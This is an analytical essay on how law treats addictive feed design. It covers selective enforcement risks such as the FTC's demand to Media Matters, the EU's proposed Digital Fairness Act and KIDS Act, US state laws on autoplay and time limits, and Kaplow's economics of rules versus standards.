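The best American evidence of a broad power being used against a critic comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices and "unfair methods of competition". The FTC's target was Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the media, rather than a platform. In November 2023, Media Matters reported that X had placed companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued.

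The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) describes what followed. Stephen Miller, who later became a senior White House official, pointed out online that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied within hours that his team was looking into the matter, and Texas announced an investigation the next day. Federal courts blocked both states' demands for documents, finding that they were probably retaliation for the article.

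Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, said in November 2024 that the agency should investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left". Trump named him chairman ten days later. In May 2025, the agency sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of material, including its methods for evaluating news sources and its communications with groups that rate websites. The law requires such a demand to describe the suspected violation and cite the relevant provision, but this one did neither.

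Media Matters sued before the FTC had tried to enforce the demand. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the agency's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the action. In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that Media Matters would probably succeed, and blocked the demand. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls such an early order against an agency "almost unheard of".

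In October, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her order. The majority presumed that agencies act in good faith, but thought the officials' own statements and two years of litigation and demands were enough at this stage to support a finding of probable retaliation. It stressed that the facts were presumably unique and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Justin Walker disagreed and called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* notes that President Obama appointed the two judges in the majority and Trump appointed Walker.

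The ACLU of D.C., which supported Media Matters in court, reports in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, a week after the appeal hearing. There will therefore be no final ruling, but the demand had already affected Media Matters. Staff told the court that other groups had stopped talking to them, that articles mentioning the FTC took longer to edit, and that they had dropped a story about conditions the agency placed on a merger between two advertising companies. The FTC did not dispute these effects but argued that Media Matters had brought them on itself.

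It is less clear how much of this was due to a vague standard. The breadth of "unfair" contributed, because it let the agency get far into an investigation without saying what Media Matters might have done wrong. But part of the problem was the power to investigate, which an agency with precise rules also needs. It has to demand documents to find out whether anyone has broken those rules, and it could send those demands to its critics.

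### "Tech censorship"

Ferguson's inquiry into "tech censorship" concerns recommenders more directly. In February 2025, the FTC asked the public for examples of platforms that had banned people, cut their income or quietly reduced their audience because of their views. Reducing a post's audience is a ranking decision, so the same broad words could support a case against a platform for promoting a post that harms teenagers and another for demoting it. There are more possible harms than ways to rank a feed, and a platform could face a case whatever it did.

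No court has decided whether that inquiry was political, but the D.C. Circuit has heard a related case from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked how an FTC investigation and the settlement of an advertising merger had harmed NewsGuard. NewsGuard wasn't one of the merging companies, so its objection to the settlement concerns a remedy.

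Similar disputes arise outside the FTC. Former Federal Communications Commission leaders from both parties asked a court to stop the agency's investigation of ABC's stations, according to Law360's *Ex-FCC Leaders Call ABC Probe Attack On Free Speech*.

### Attorneys general of both parties

Most state attorneys general are elected, and many later run for higher office. The consumer laws they enforce use vague words like "deceptive" and "unconscionable", so one might expect Democrats and Republicans to go after different companies.

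Vague standards mostly haven't led to selective enforcement in cases about feeds. Colorado's Democratic attorney general and Tennessee's Republican one helped lead the states that sued Meta in 2023, and 47 states later joined the settlement. A bipartisan group of attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024. Nevada, under a Democratic attorney general, and Utah, under a Republican one, each sued Meta, TikTok and Snap. The defendants are usually large, famous companies, which is consistent with officials wanting either to prevent the most harm or to get the most attention.

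The parties differ more when the target is known for its opinions. In Texas, Ken Paxton, a Republican, used a law on deceptive trade practices to investigate Media Matters, which he called a "radical anti-free speech organization" (*Media Matters v. Paxton*, D.C. Circuit, 2025). In New Jersey, a Democratic attorney general demanded documents, including information about donors, from an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that he suspected of misleading people. The Supreme Court ruled in spring 2026 that the centre could bring its challenge in federal court, but it did not find that the attorney general had acted out of dislike for the centre's views. Media Matters, which is on the other side of American politics from the centre, cited the decision in its own favour (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

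These are only examples. A proper test would list every service with similar features and compare which ones each state pursued, allowing for the number of local users and the evidence available. Judging from these examples alone, partisan enforcement seems a bigger danger with laws about what a feed shows than with laws about how long it keeps people watching.

### Why it is hard to prove

David Wayte refused to register for possible military service and wrote to officials to tell them so. Several hundred thousand other young men had also failed to register, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by somebody else. Most of them were outspoken opponents of the draft, as officials had expected. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough to prove unconstitutional selective prosecution. Wayte had to show that the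 government chose its policy at least partly because it would lead to the prosecution of protesters.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences asked for the prosecutors' files. They had evidence that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases that the local public defender's office closed in 1991. The Court refused because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. Defendants therefore need some evidence of unequal treatment before they can see the files, which often contain that evidence.

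A platform would have the same trouble. X could point out that Meta also sells blue ticks, but the Commission could answer that Meta checks people's identity documents. To show that YouTube's autoplay keeps as many teenagers awake, TikTok would need data that only YouTube has. The vaguer the standard, the more easily an official can justify treating two companies differently, because almost any difference between them might matter to whether a design is "manipulative".

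Selective enforcement is no easier to challenge under EU law. A company can't escape a fine by showing that the Commission wrongly spared someone else. It can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision for "misuse of powers", but it needs objective and consistent evidence that the Commission acted for a purpose other than the one it gave.

Media Matters got further because it claimed retaliation for speech, which meant it didn't have to find a similar organization that officials had left alone. Its opponents had also been unusually open in public about their motives. An official with the same motive who said nothing in public would have been much harder to stop, so the cases that courts uncover are a poor guide to how often selective enforcement happens.

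### Precise rules that many people break

Neither Wayte nor Armstrong was charged under a vague law. The duty to register for the draft was clear, and so was the ban on crack. A precise rule also leaves officials free to choose whom to charge if enough people break it. If most drivers do 55 in a 50 zone, the police have a valid reason to stop any of them.

American courts largely accept this. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), officers in Washington stopped a car for minor traffic offences, and the defendants argued that the officers really wanted to look for drugs. The Supreme Court held that the officers' motive didn't make the stop unreasonable if they had good reason to think the driver had broken a traffic law. A precise rule can even help an official who enforces it selectively, because a driver who was plainly speeding gets little sympathy for saying that others were too.

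Specific rules for feeds could also be enforced selectively. If a law required autoplay to be off for every minor and half the industry failed to comply, an attorney general could still start with the company he disliked. Trump's accusation followed a fine under the Digital Markets Act, which has more specific duties than the Digital Services Act.

A precise rule does narrow the official's other choices, though. The official can't use a rule about autoplay against streaks, or decide after the fact that hurt feelings count as harm. A company can protect itself by complying, whereas under a ban on "manipulative recommendation" it may never be sure it has complied. That protection depends on the rule being cheap enough that most companies follow it.

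Vague standards make selective enforcement easier to do and harder to detect, but there is little evidence that they cause much of it. The European count doesn't show the bias that critics allege, and the clearest American abuse began with an official's hostility to Media Matters. He might have found a precise rule almost as useful if Media Matters had broken one.

### Guidelines, independence and reasons

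Guidelines limit a regulator's discretion over which features to target and what counts as harm much more than its discretion over which company to pursue first. For example, if a regulator announced that it would treat autoplay after 11 p.m. for under-16s as a warning sign, a company it then pursued over a daytime streak feature could ask why.

Published priorities can help there. For instance, a regulator could say that it ranks cases by the number of children affected, and outsiders could check whether it did. But only neutral priorities constrain officials. Ferguson's were not neutral, though announcing them in advance did give Media Matters evidence to show the judge.

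Regulators' independence is meant to keep politicians from controlling enforcement. Congress designed the FTC with five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, two months before the demand to Media Matters, so no Democratic commissioner was there to object. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires national regulators to act with "complete independence", but the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, is a political body. Although its members must not take instructions from governments, they also propose laws and handle trade talks with Washington.

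The Commission has a stronger duty to give reasons than regulators in many other places. Its preliminary findings and the right to reply protect a company under investigation well, but they don't explain why the Commission isn't pursuing another company. The Commission could partly address this by publishing short reasons when it examines a service and decides not to open a case. YouTube would be a good place to start. These notices would take staff time and might embarrass companies that had done nothing wrong, so the Commission would probably want to limit them to the few dozen services on its list.

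### Direct enforcement under the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission may soon have a much wider choice of what to enforce. On 11 November 2026, it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. National authorities currently enforce the Directive through 27 sets of national law. The EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the main reason for replacing the Directive with a regulation is to let the Commission enforce the rules, since it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

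Under the proposal, the Commission could itself investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In the existing rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, that phrase covers practices likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities could still impose their own fines in coordinated cases, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

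The difference is large for a global company. Suppose one has a turnover of €100 billion, including €25 billion from the EU, and its practice affects every member state. The maximum national fine would have to be at least €1 billion, while the Commission could fine the company up to €6 billion. That gives the Commission a lot of leverage in settlement talks, where outsiders see least of what it asks for.

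With central enforcement, a company wouldn't face a strict authority in one country and a lax one in the next, and a government would find it harder to protect a favoured national company. But if the Commission went easy on a company for the sake of a trade deal, the whole EU would be affected unless national authorities were still free and willing to act.

The proposal combines precise duties with a general ban on interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, from Amazon to a candle shop. The Commission could also add designs to a blacklist by delegated act, so the same institution would write some of the prohibitions and choose whom to fine for breaking them. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and they could ask for published criteria for which cases the Commission takes and when it settles.

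They might also ask for a public record of cases like the one under the Digital Services Act, though it would be less informative. Under the Act, anyone can compare the 12 companies that have faced proceedings with the 12 that haven't, but nobody has a list of every trader in Europe whose website might manipulate someone.

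## What specific design rules have been written or proposed?

The proposed Digital Fairness Act combines its general ban with narrower duties, and legislators elsewhere have written similar ones. Such rules can fix whether a feature may exist, whether it starts on or off, whether people can turn it off, when it may run, or what data it may use. For autoplay, the results are quite different:

| Kind of rule | What it would mean for autoplay |
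|---|---|
| Banned feature | The next video never starts by itself |
| Off by default | It starts by itself only if the user has turned autoplay on |
| Required off switch | It starts by itself until the user turns autoplay off |
| Time limit | It stops starting by itself at 10 pm, or after an hour |
| Data limit | It starts by itself, but the service may not choose it from the user's history |

Legislators often choose a different kind of rule for each age group. The European Union's two current proposals would ban some features for children and let adults switch them on or off.

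### Banned features

In 2024, Utah passed one of the plainest bans. Social media companies would have had to disable "autoplay functions that continuously play content without user interaction" on minors' accounts, along with endless scrolling and notifications "prompting repeated user engagement". An inspector could test for autoplay by opening a child's account and waiting for a video to end, without having to ask whether the child wanted the next one. The notification rule would take more judgment to apply, since a message from a friend also prompts people to come back. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect because it probably violated the First Amendment.

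The European Commission proposed a similar ban in September 2026, in the EU KIDS Act. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the act would forbid features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks for children. A regulator wouldn't have to judge whether a particular streak is good for a particular child, but a twelve-year-old who practises Spanish every day to keep her streak would lose it. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the EU also plans to keep under-13s off social media and to make companies keep their platforms safe for minors. "Safe" is a standard, so regulators would still have to make broad judgments about what meets it.

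Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. Both are still proposals that the European Parliament and the Council must agree on before they become law.

*European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* describes a non-binding text that goes beyond interface features and calls for a ban on "engagement-based recommender algorithms" for minors. This would be much harder to check than a ban on autoplay, because someone would have to decide how much weight on watch time makes a recommender engagement-based. Facebook's ranking, for example, combines predicted watch time with predicted survey answers.

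The Digital Fairness Act would ban paid loot boxes, which are video game purchases with random contents, for under-18s. Companies would have to tell adults the odds and let them turn loot boxes off. A ban is harder to write for a video feed, where the next video is also a surprise but nobody pays for it and no odds are published.

### Article 10 and the ten forbidden patterns

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep existing standards and add rules to them. It supports both choices with a 2024 review, which found that consumer law based on principles gave businesses enough certainty for a varied market, but also that gaps and legal uncertainty significantly affected consumers and businesses.

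Article 10(1), the general ban, prohibits traders from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording is familiar from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Article 10 lacks Article 25's limits on scope, so a language app that teaches only its own lessons could have to justify its streak feature.

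Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also write into law the Commission's existing view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That would make it harder for a company to argue that someone who scrolls for another half an hour has made no decision that consumer law protects.

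Article 10(2) refers to an annex of ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Stanciuc (2026) adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras.

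Domínguez de Olazábal argues that existing law often forbids such designs, but that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. With the annex, a regulator who saw a shop claim that only five items were left could check the stock. Some entries would still require judgment. If an app asks to send notifications on Monday and asks again on Thursday, the regulator has to decide whether that is a repeated attempt to change the user's mind. Still, it is easier to argue about the number of requests than about whether the user decided freely.

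The patterns these commentators describe mostly concern shopping, sign-ups and refusals. They do not include the order of a feed, so rules against them would not help the girl with the diet videos.

Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add patterns to the annex or change the existing ones by delegated act. At present, only the EU's legislators can amend the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. Companies would still have a written rule to follow, but the Commission could make a design illegal throughout the EU without Parliament ever having debated it.

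### Features that start switched off

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 14 of the proposal would require companies to keep virtual currency bought with real money off by default for minors until a parent approves. The rule would cover games aimed at minors and games that the company knows minors play.

For feeds, the closest European equivalent is the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, covers the features that should be off by default for children, including streaks, read receipts, autoplay and push notifications.

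EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposed that features encouraging people to spend time or money should be off by default for adults too. Companies could turn them on only after "explicit user choice", and users would get a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again.

A default rule is attractive because nobody in government has to decide whether autoplay is good for people. Allcott and colleagues suggested calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and a default rule gives each user roughly that choice. The learner can turn her streak on, and the viewer who wants to be asleep by midnight can leave autoplay off.

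A regulator would still have to decide what counts as a choice. A company could show people a large green button that turns everything on, and someone who taps it to get to her messages has hardly chosen autoplay. For children, the company also has to know which users are children and, if the rule requires parental consent, who their parents are.

### The off switch in Article 17

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, which it recognises can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Ströbele Romero also lists misleading push notifications. The main duty is to let people switch these features off.

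In a big change from the Directive's usual test, Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the chapter on digital fairness unfair in itself. A regulator would therefore not have to show that a missing switch had affected anyone's decision.

The Commission had considered going further. In early 2025, its options included switching such features off by default and banning particularly harmful ones aimed at children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the final proposal, rejected turning the features off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

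Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defended the decision by saying that addictive design can harm adults too but that many of them like these features. Her examples, streaks for sport and language learning, are good ones, but they are weak evidence about autoplay. Someone who keeps a language streak has usually decided to learn a language, whereas a viewer may not have decided anything when the next video starts. The Commission could have required a way to turn streaks off and the user's permission to turn autoplay on, but Article 17 treats them alike.

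The concern about business models is harder to assess. Many people never change their settings, including people who would like autoplay, so companies might lose a lot if it were off by default, even if most people wanted it.

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 400 would want autoplay on reflection, and only one person in ten ever changes a setting. If autoplay is on by default with an off switch, 60 of the 600 people who don't want it turn it off and 540 keep it. If autoplay is off by default, 40 of the 400 who want it turn it on and 360 go without. When both groups are equally likely to change the setting, the default that most users want suits more people. But the two mistakes aren't equally serious, because a person without autoplay has to tap for each video, while a person with it may lose an hour of sleep.

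These numbers are invented, and the real share of people who want autoplay is unknown. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to such features. But these respondents had chosen to answer a consultation and already wanted a law. They were also choosing a rule for everybody rather than a setting for themselves.

The impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on a judgment about which hours people would rather have spent elsewhere.

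### Cookie banners and switches that don't stay off

Several members of the European Parliament dislike the off switch. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default and says leaving the work to users isn't enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, predicts a new "stupid cookie banner" and says technology companies wanted this kind of opt-out. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that people will tire of confusing controls and that companies will then use that frustration to argue for weakening the law.

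The comparison with cookie banners may support the opposite conclusion. Companies show those banners because they need consent before using most tracking cookies. Under an opt-out rule, a company can leave autoplay running without asking. Under an opt-in rule, it would have a reason to keep asking for permission, so features that start switched off might produce more banners unless the law limited the requests. The annex's ban on nagging could help limit them. But an opt-out rule could produce pop-ups too, because Virkkunen says the off switch must be "very visible" and a company might comply by putting it in one.

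According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter. It would apply, for example, if a company let users switch autoplay off but turned it back on overnight.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned to the profiled feed after people had chosen the one without profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect the user's choice, and Meta said it would appeal.

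A switch that resets itself is an easy case, but when a switch is hard to find, the regulator has to decide how much inconvenience undermines the duty. The Act could settle this by limiting the number of taps needed to reach the switch.

Companies would have twelve months after the Act entered into force to make these changes. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this short, since companies would need to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

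### Features that Article 17 doesn't name

Article 17 may cover more than the features it lists. Stanciuc describes the off switch as applying to features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". If that description is right, Article 17 would be a vague standard rather than a specific rule for unlisted features, because a regulator would have to decide what compulsive use is, how many people must experience it and whether the company should have expected it.

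The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank in Washington, objects to this part of the proposal. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, says that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. He expects arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement.

Grady's objection is strongest for features nobody has listed. A recipe app might end each recipe with a photograph of another dish, and its lawyers could not be sure whether that needs a switch. The objection matters less for autoplay, which is listed, as long as the law covers every listed feature regardless of its effect. But if a company could avoid the rule by arguing that its autoplay doesn't encourage compulsive use, the regulator would need evidence about each service. A music service that plays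 the next track on an album would probably make that argument, with some justification.

The word "foreseen" helps a little, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to create a compulsion. Meta could hardly claim that it didn't foresee one, given its own research on autoplay and endless scroll. The word "reasonably" should also stop a company from escaping the duty by doing no research.

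A mistaken decision would do less harm under this rule than under a ban. If a regulator wrongly decided that the recipe photographs were addictive, the app would have to add a switch for them, and everyone who liked the photographs could keep them. The mistake would do the company more harm if the regulator also fined it for not having added the switch a year earlier. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission could add features to Article 17 by delegated act. If it had to do this before requiring a switch for an unlisted feature, companies would get notice and the Commission could still respond to new designs.

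AI interactions are hard to list clearly. Autoplay starts and stops at an obvious point, but a companion chatbot might end each evening by asking what the user is doing tomorrow. The question could be ordinary conversation or a way to bring the user back, and the company would have to build a switch that removed such questions only when they were meant to bring the user back.

A company that provided every required switch might still break Article 10. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some addictive features could be unlawful under the general bans even when people can opt out, and she doesn't want the switch to become a defence for manipulation. Her concern is reasonable, because if few people use a switch, it does little to protect the rest. But if the switch is no defence, a company that follows Article 17 exactly still can't be sure its autoplay is lawful.

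The test for vulnerable consumers is also open to argument. It would cover disability, age, credulity and any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognising that vulnerability can come from someone's personal situation. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. But a regulator might not consider the ordinary tiredness of the viewer at half past midnight grave enough to qualify, even though it keeps them watching.

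### Limits on hours

Virginia passed a law that restricts children under 16 to "one hour per day, per service or application" on social media unless a parent changes the limit. It took effect in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked enforcement the following month after NetChoice challenged it under the First Amendment.

An enforcer of this rule needs to know how long someone used a service and how old the person is, but not what they watched. Age is harder to establish, and the law requires only "commercially reasonable methods" for doing so, which is another standard. Because the limit applies to each app separately, whatever the content, a fifteen-year-old could spend five hours a day across five apps, while a friend who uses only YouTube to watch physics lessons would have to stop after an hour.

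Limits on notifications are less restrictive. New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act forbids platforms to notify minors about an "addictive feed" between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. Platforms may still send these notifications at other hours, and minors can still open the app overnight. An enforcer only has to check the notification's time and subject, the user's age and whether a parent consented.

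China has the strictest well-known time limit, although it applies to online games and not to feeds. Since September 2021, game companies have been allowed to let minors play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. The rule depends on players registering under their real names, which requires an identification system that many other countries would be reluctant to build. Also in September 2021, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced its own limit of 40 minutes a day for users under 14.

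### Limits on the data a feed may use

The other main part of New York's Act requires a platform to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an addictive feed. The Act's definition of an addictive feed is close to the one in California's SB 976. It depends on whether the feed uses "information associated with the user or the user's device", not on whether the feed manipulates anyone.

Both laws apply only if these feeds are a "significant part" of the service. In September 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, proposed rules that set the threshold at 20% of the time users spend on the platform. A messaging app where people spend five minutes of each hour in a feed would fall below it. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but a company can use its own records to tell whether it meets the threshold. The Act's restrictions take effect 180 days after the final rules.

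A data rule can also favour some signals over others without banning any. The Commission's guidelines on minors recommend giving more importance to what children explicitly tell a service than to what it infers from their behaviour. Pressing "not interested" would then count for more than pausing on a diet video. But the guidelines don't specify how much more weight explicit feedback would need in a ranking formula.

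The Digital Fairness Act limits the use of data for advertising but, going by commentators' descriptions, not for ranking. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, and would restrict the use of sensitive data for people of any age. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not. The Commission therefore kept the limits based on age and type of data but dropped the ban that would have required someone to identify exploitation.

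Article 13, on personalised prices, takes the opposite approach. It applies only when the trader knows that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable and the pricing is "reasonably likely to cause harm". A regulator would have to assess the harm as well as the data.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated recommenders directly since March 2022, through provisions issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies. The provisions combine a broad standard with a requirement that users be able to turn recommendations off. Article 8 forbids algorithmic models that break the law or violate ethics, for instance by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. It doesn't define addiction, so it gives officials at least as much discretion as the European ban on manipulation does.

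The rule on the switch is more specific, requiring providers to let people turn off algorithmic recommendation or choose recommendations that don't target their personal characteristics. Providers must also let people select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. The girl with the diet videos could in principle delete a tag for weight loss, if the service had given her one and she recognised it as the reason for her feed. An inspector can check that the controls exist, but would need access to the system to learn whether deleting a tag changes what it recommends.

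In November 2024, China's Cyberspace Administration and other agencies began a campaign against several uses of algorithms, including feeds that trap people in an "information cocoon". They told companies not to get users hooked by pushing highly similar content. The European Commission later made a similar complaint about rabbit holes on TikTok, and neither set a numerical limit.

The maximum fine for most breaches, including breaches of Article 8, is only 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), although officials can also order a service to suspend updates. Officials who inspect a feed for signs of addiction can also object to its politics, because the provisions require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", a phrase Chinese officials use for uplifting and politically acceptable material.

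## Do specific rules work better than general standards?

China's provisions on recommenders combine a standard with a specific rule. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) sets out the best-known economic theory of when each is worth having. He treats the choice as one of timing. In the case of autoplay, somebody has to work out what the law requires either before companies act or afterwards.

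### When a rule is worth writing

A rule usually costs more to create, because legislators have to study a feature before they know how much trouble it will cause. A standard costs more to apply, because every company's lawyers and every court have to work out what it means. The more often a question comes up, the more a rule saves. If W is the cost of writing a law and A is the cost of applying it to one service, the rule is cheaper once the number of services exceeds:

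(W for the rule − W for the standard) / (A for the standard − A for the rule)

To use invented numbers, suppose a ban on autoplay costs €10 million to research and pass, and €5,000 per service to check. A ban on "manipulative design" costs only €1 million to pass, but each service then requires €200,000 of evidence, experts and lawyers. The autoplay ban is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 46 services. For a feature that only three companies use, it would make sense to let a court apply the general standard.

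The cases a rule covers also have to be alike, since a short rule for very different cases will often be wrong. Suppose 1,000 services offer video or music to teenagers, and 400 of them keep people longer than they would want on reflection. Autoplay is the cause on 300 of those, and the other 100 hold people by other means. Autoplay also runs on 150 harmless services, such as an app that plays the next track of an album.

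| | Harmful services left alone | Harmless services restricted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Ban on autoplay | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Standard, if courts are wrong 10% of the time | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Standard, if courts are wrong 20% of the time | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Standard, if courts are wrong 30% of the time | 120 | 180 | 300 |

The standard makes fewer mistakes as long as courts are wrong less than a quarter of the time. But judging all 1,000 services would cost €201 million, compared with €15 million for the ban. At a 20% error rate, spending the extra €186 million avoids 50 mistakes, or about €3.7 million per mistake avoided. That may be worth it if a typical mistake leaves thousands of teenagers short of sleep, but probably not if it only makes people tap a button between songs.

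No regulator could judge all 1,000 services. Suppose courts judge 50, and the companies behind the other 950 have to guess what the standard requires. If courts are wrong 20% of the time and companies 40%, they make 10 + 380 = 390 mistakes, which is barely better than having no law. Kaplow argues more generally that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Companies might ignore the ban on autoplay too, but if one in five of those with autoplay did so, the number of mistakes would rise only from 250 to 280.

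Kaplow also distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is. A rule can have exceptions, so it need not be as crude as people often complain. If the ban exempted albums and series that the user had picked, it might spare 100 of the 150 harmless services and allow 20 more harmful ones. The ban would then make 120 + 50 = 170 mistakes, fewer than the standard makes at a 20% error rate. A court applying a standard can also be crude, for instance if it condemns anything that increases watch time.

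Nobody knows how often courts decide cases about feeds wrongly. Measuring this would require an agreed list of harmful services, and regulators with such a list would have little need for the courts.

### The case for writing it down

People who favour rules usually have reasons beyond cost. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia argued in a 1989 essay, *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, that a judge who announces a general rule has to follow it in the next case, even if he would prefer the other side to win. Scalia thought a rule could also give a judge courage, because he can point to it when he has to decide for someone unpopular. For example, a rule might help a judge who had to decide for TikTok against a grieving family.

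Specific rules also make it easier to treat companies equally. Two apps with the same autoplay get the same ruling from courts in Texas and Tennessee, and officials have less room to choose their targets.

Specific rules are practical for companies because software can check compliance. A program can test an app for autoplay before each release, but nobody can write one that tests for manipulation. A large platform can pay lawyers to guess what a general standard means, but a five-person company making a recipe app can't, so it may drop a harmless feature or ignore the law.

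Some supporters of rules want only certain kinds. *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asks for explicit prohibitions on misleading interfaces but no "design mandates". A ban on fake countdowns leaves a company free to build its page in any other way, whereas an order to use a particular layout doesn't. EFF also opposes mandatory age verification because it expands surveillance, and that objection is a real problem for any rule that covers only minors. Some rules could count as either a prohibition or a mandate, such as a law requiring autoplay to be off by default.

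### Getting around a list

The usual objection to a list of banned features is that companies will design around it. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds, while TikTok waits for a swipe. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) notes that the swipe could count as active consent. A ban on videos that play "without user interaction", like Utah's, would cover Netflix-style autoplay but might miss TikTok's feed, which many people find harder to leave. Utah needed a separate ban on endless scrolling to cover that feed. A company could also replace autoplay with a large pulsing button and the first two seconds of the next video.

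But a company that gets around a rule usually loses some of the benefit of the banned design. If the pulsing button produces only half as much extra viewing as autoplay did, the ban has still cut the extra viewing by half.

Lists also go out of date. One written in 2010 might have banned the requests that Facebook games sent to players' friends, but it would not have covered short video. The wording of a standard stays applicable for longer, although a court applying an old standard to a new feature may have only old cases to guide it.

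A deeper objection to specific rules is that banning one feature leaves the company with the same reason to invent another. In a policy brief on the Digital Fairness Act, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that autoplay and infinite scroll are symptoms of a conflict between users and a company that profits from their time and attention. They want the law to ban "hostile and unfair design" that structurally subjects users to the provider's interests.

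This is probably right about the motive, but as a legal test it is at least as vague as "manipulative", because most businesses arrange things to suit themselves. Supermarkets, for example, are often said to put the milk at the back so that customers walk past everything else. Albert and his co-authors also give some evidence against broad duties. They report that in three rounds of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, platforms have largely avoided assessing the risks of engagement-based recommenders and have tended to blame "bad actors" who post harmful material. A company can do this more easily when it has to assess "systemic risks" than when it has to show whether autoplay is off.

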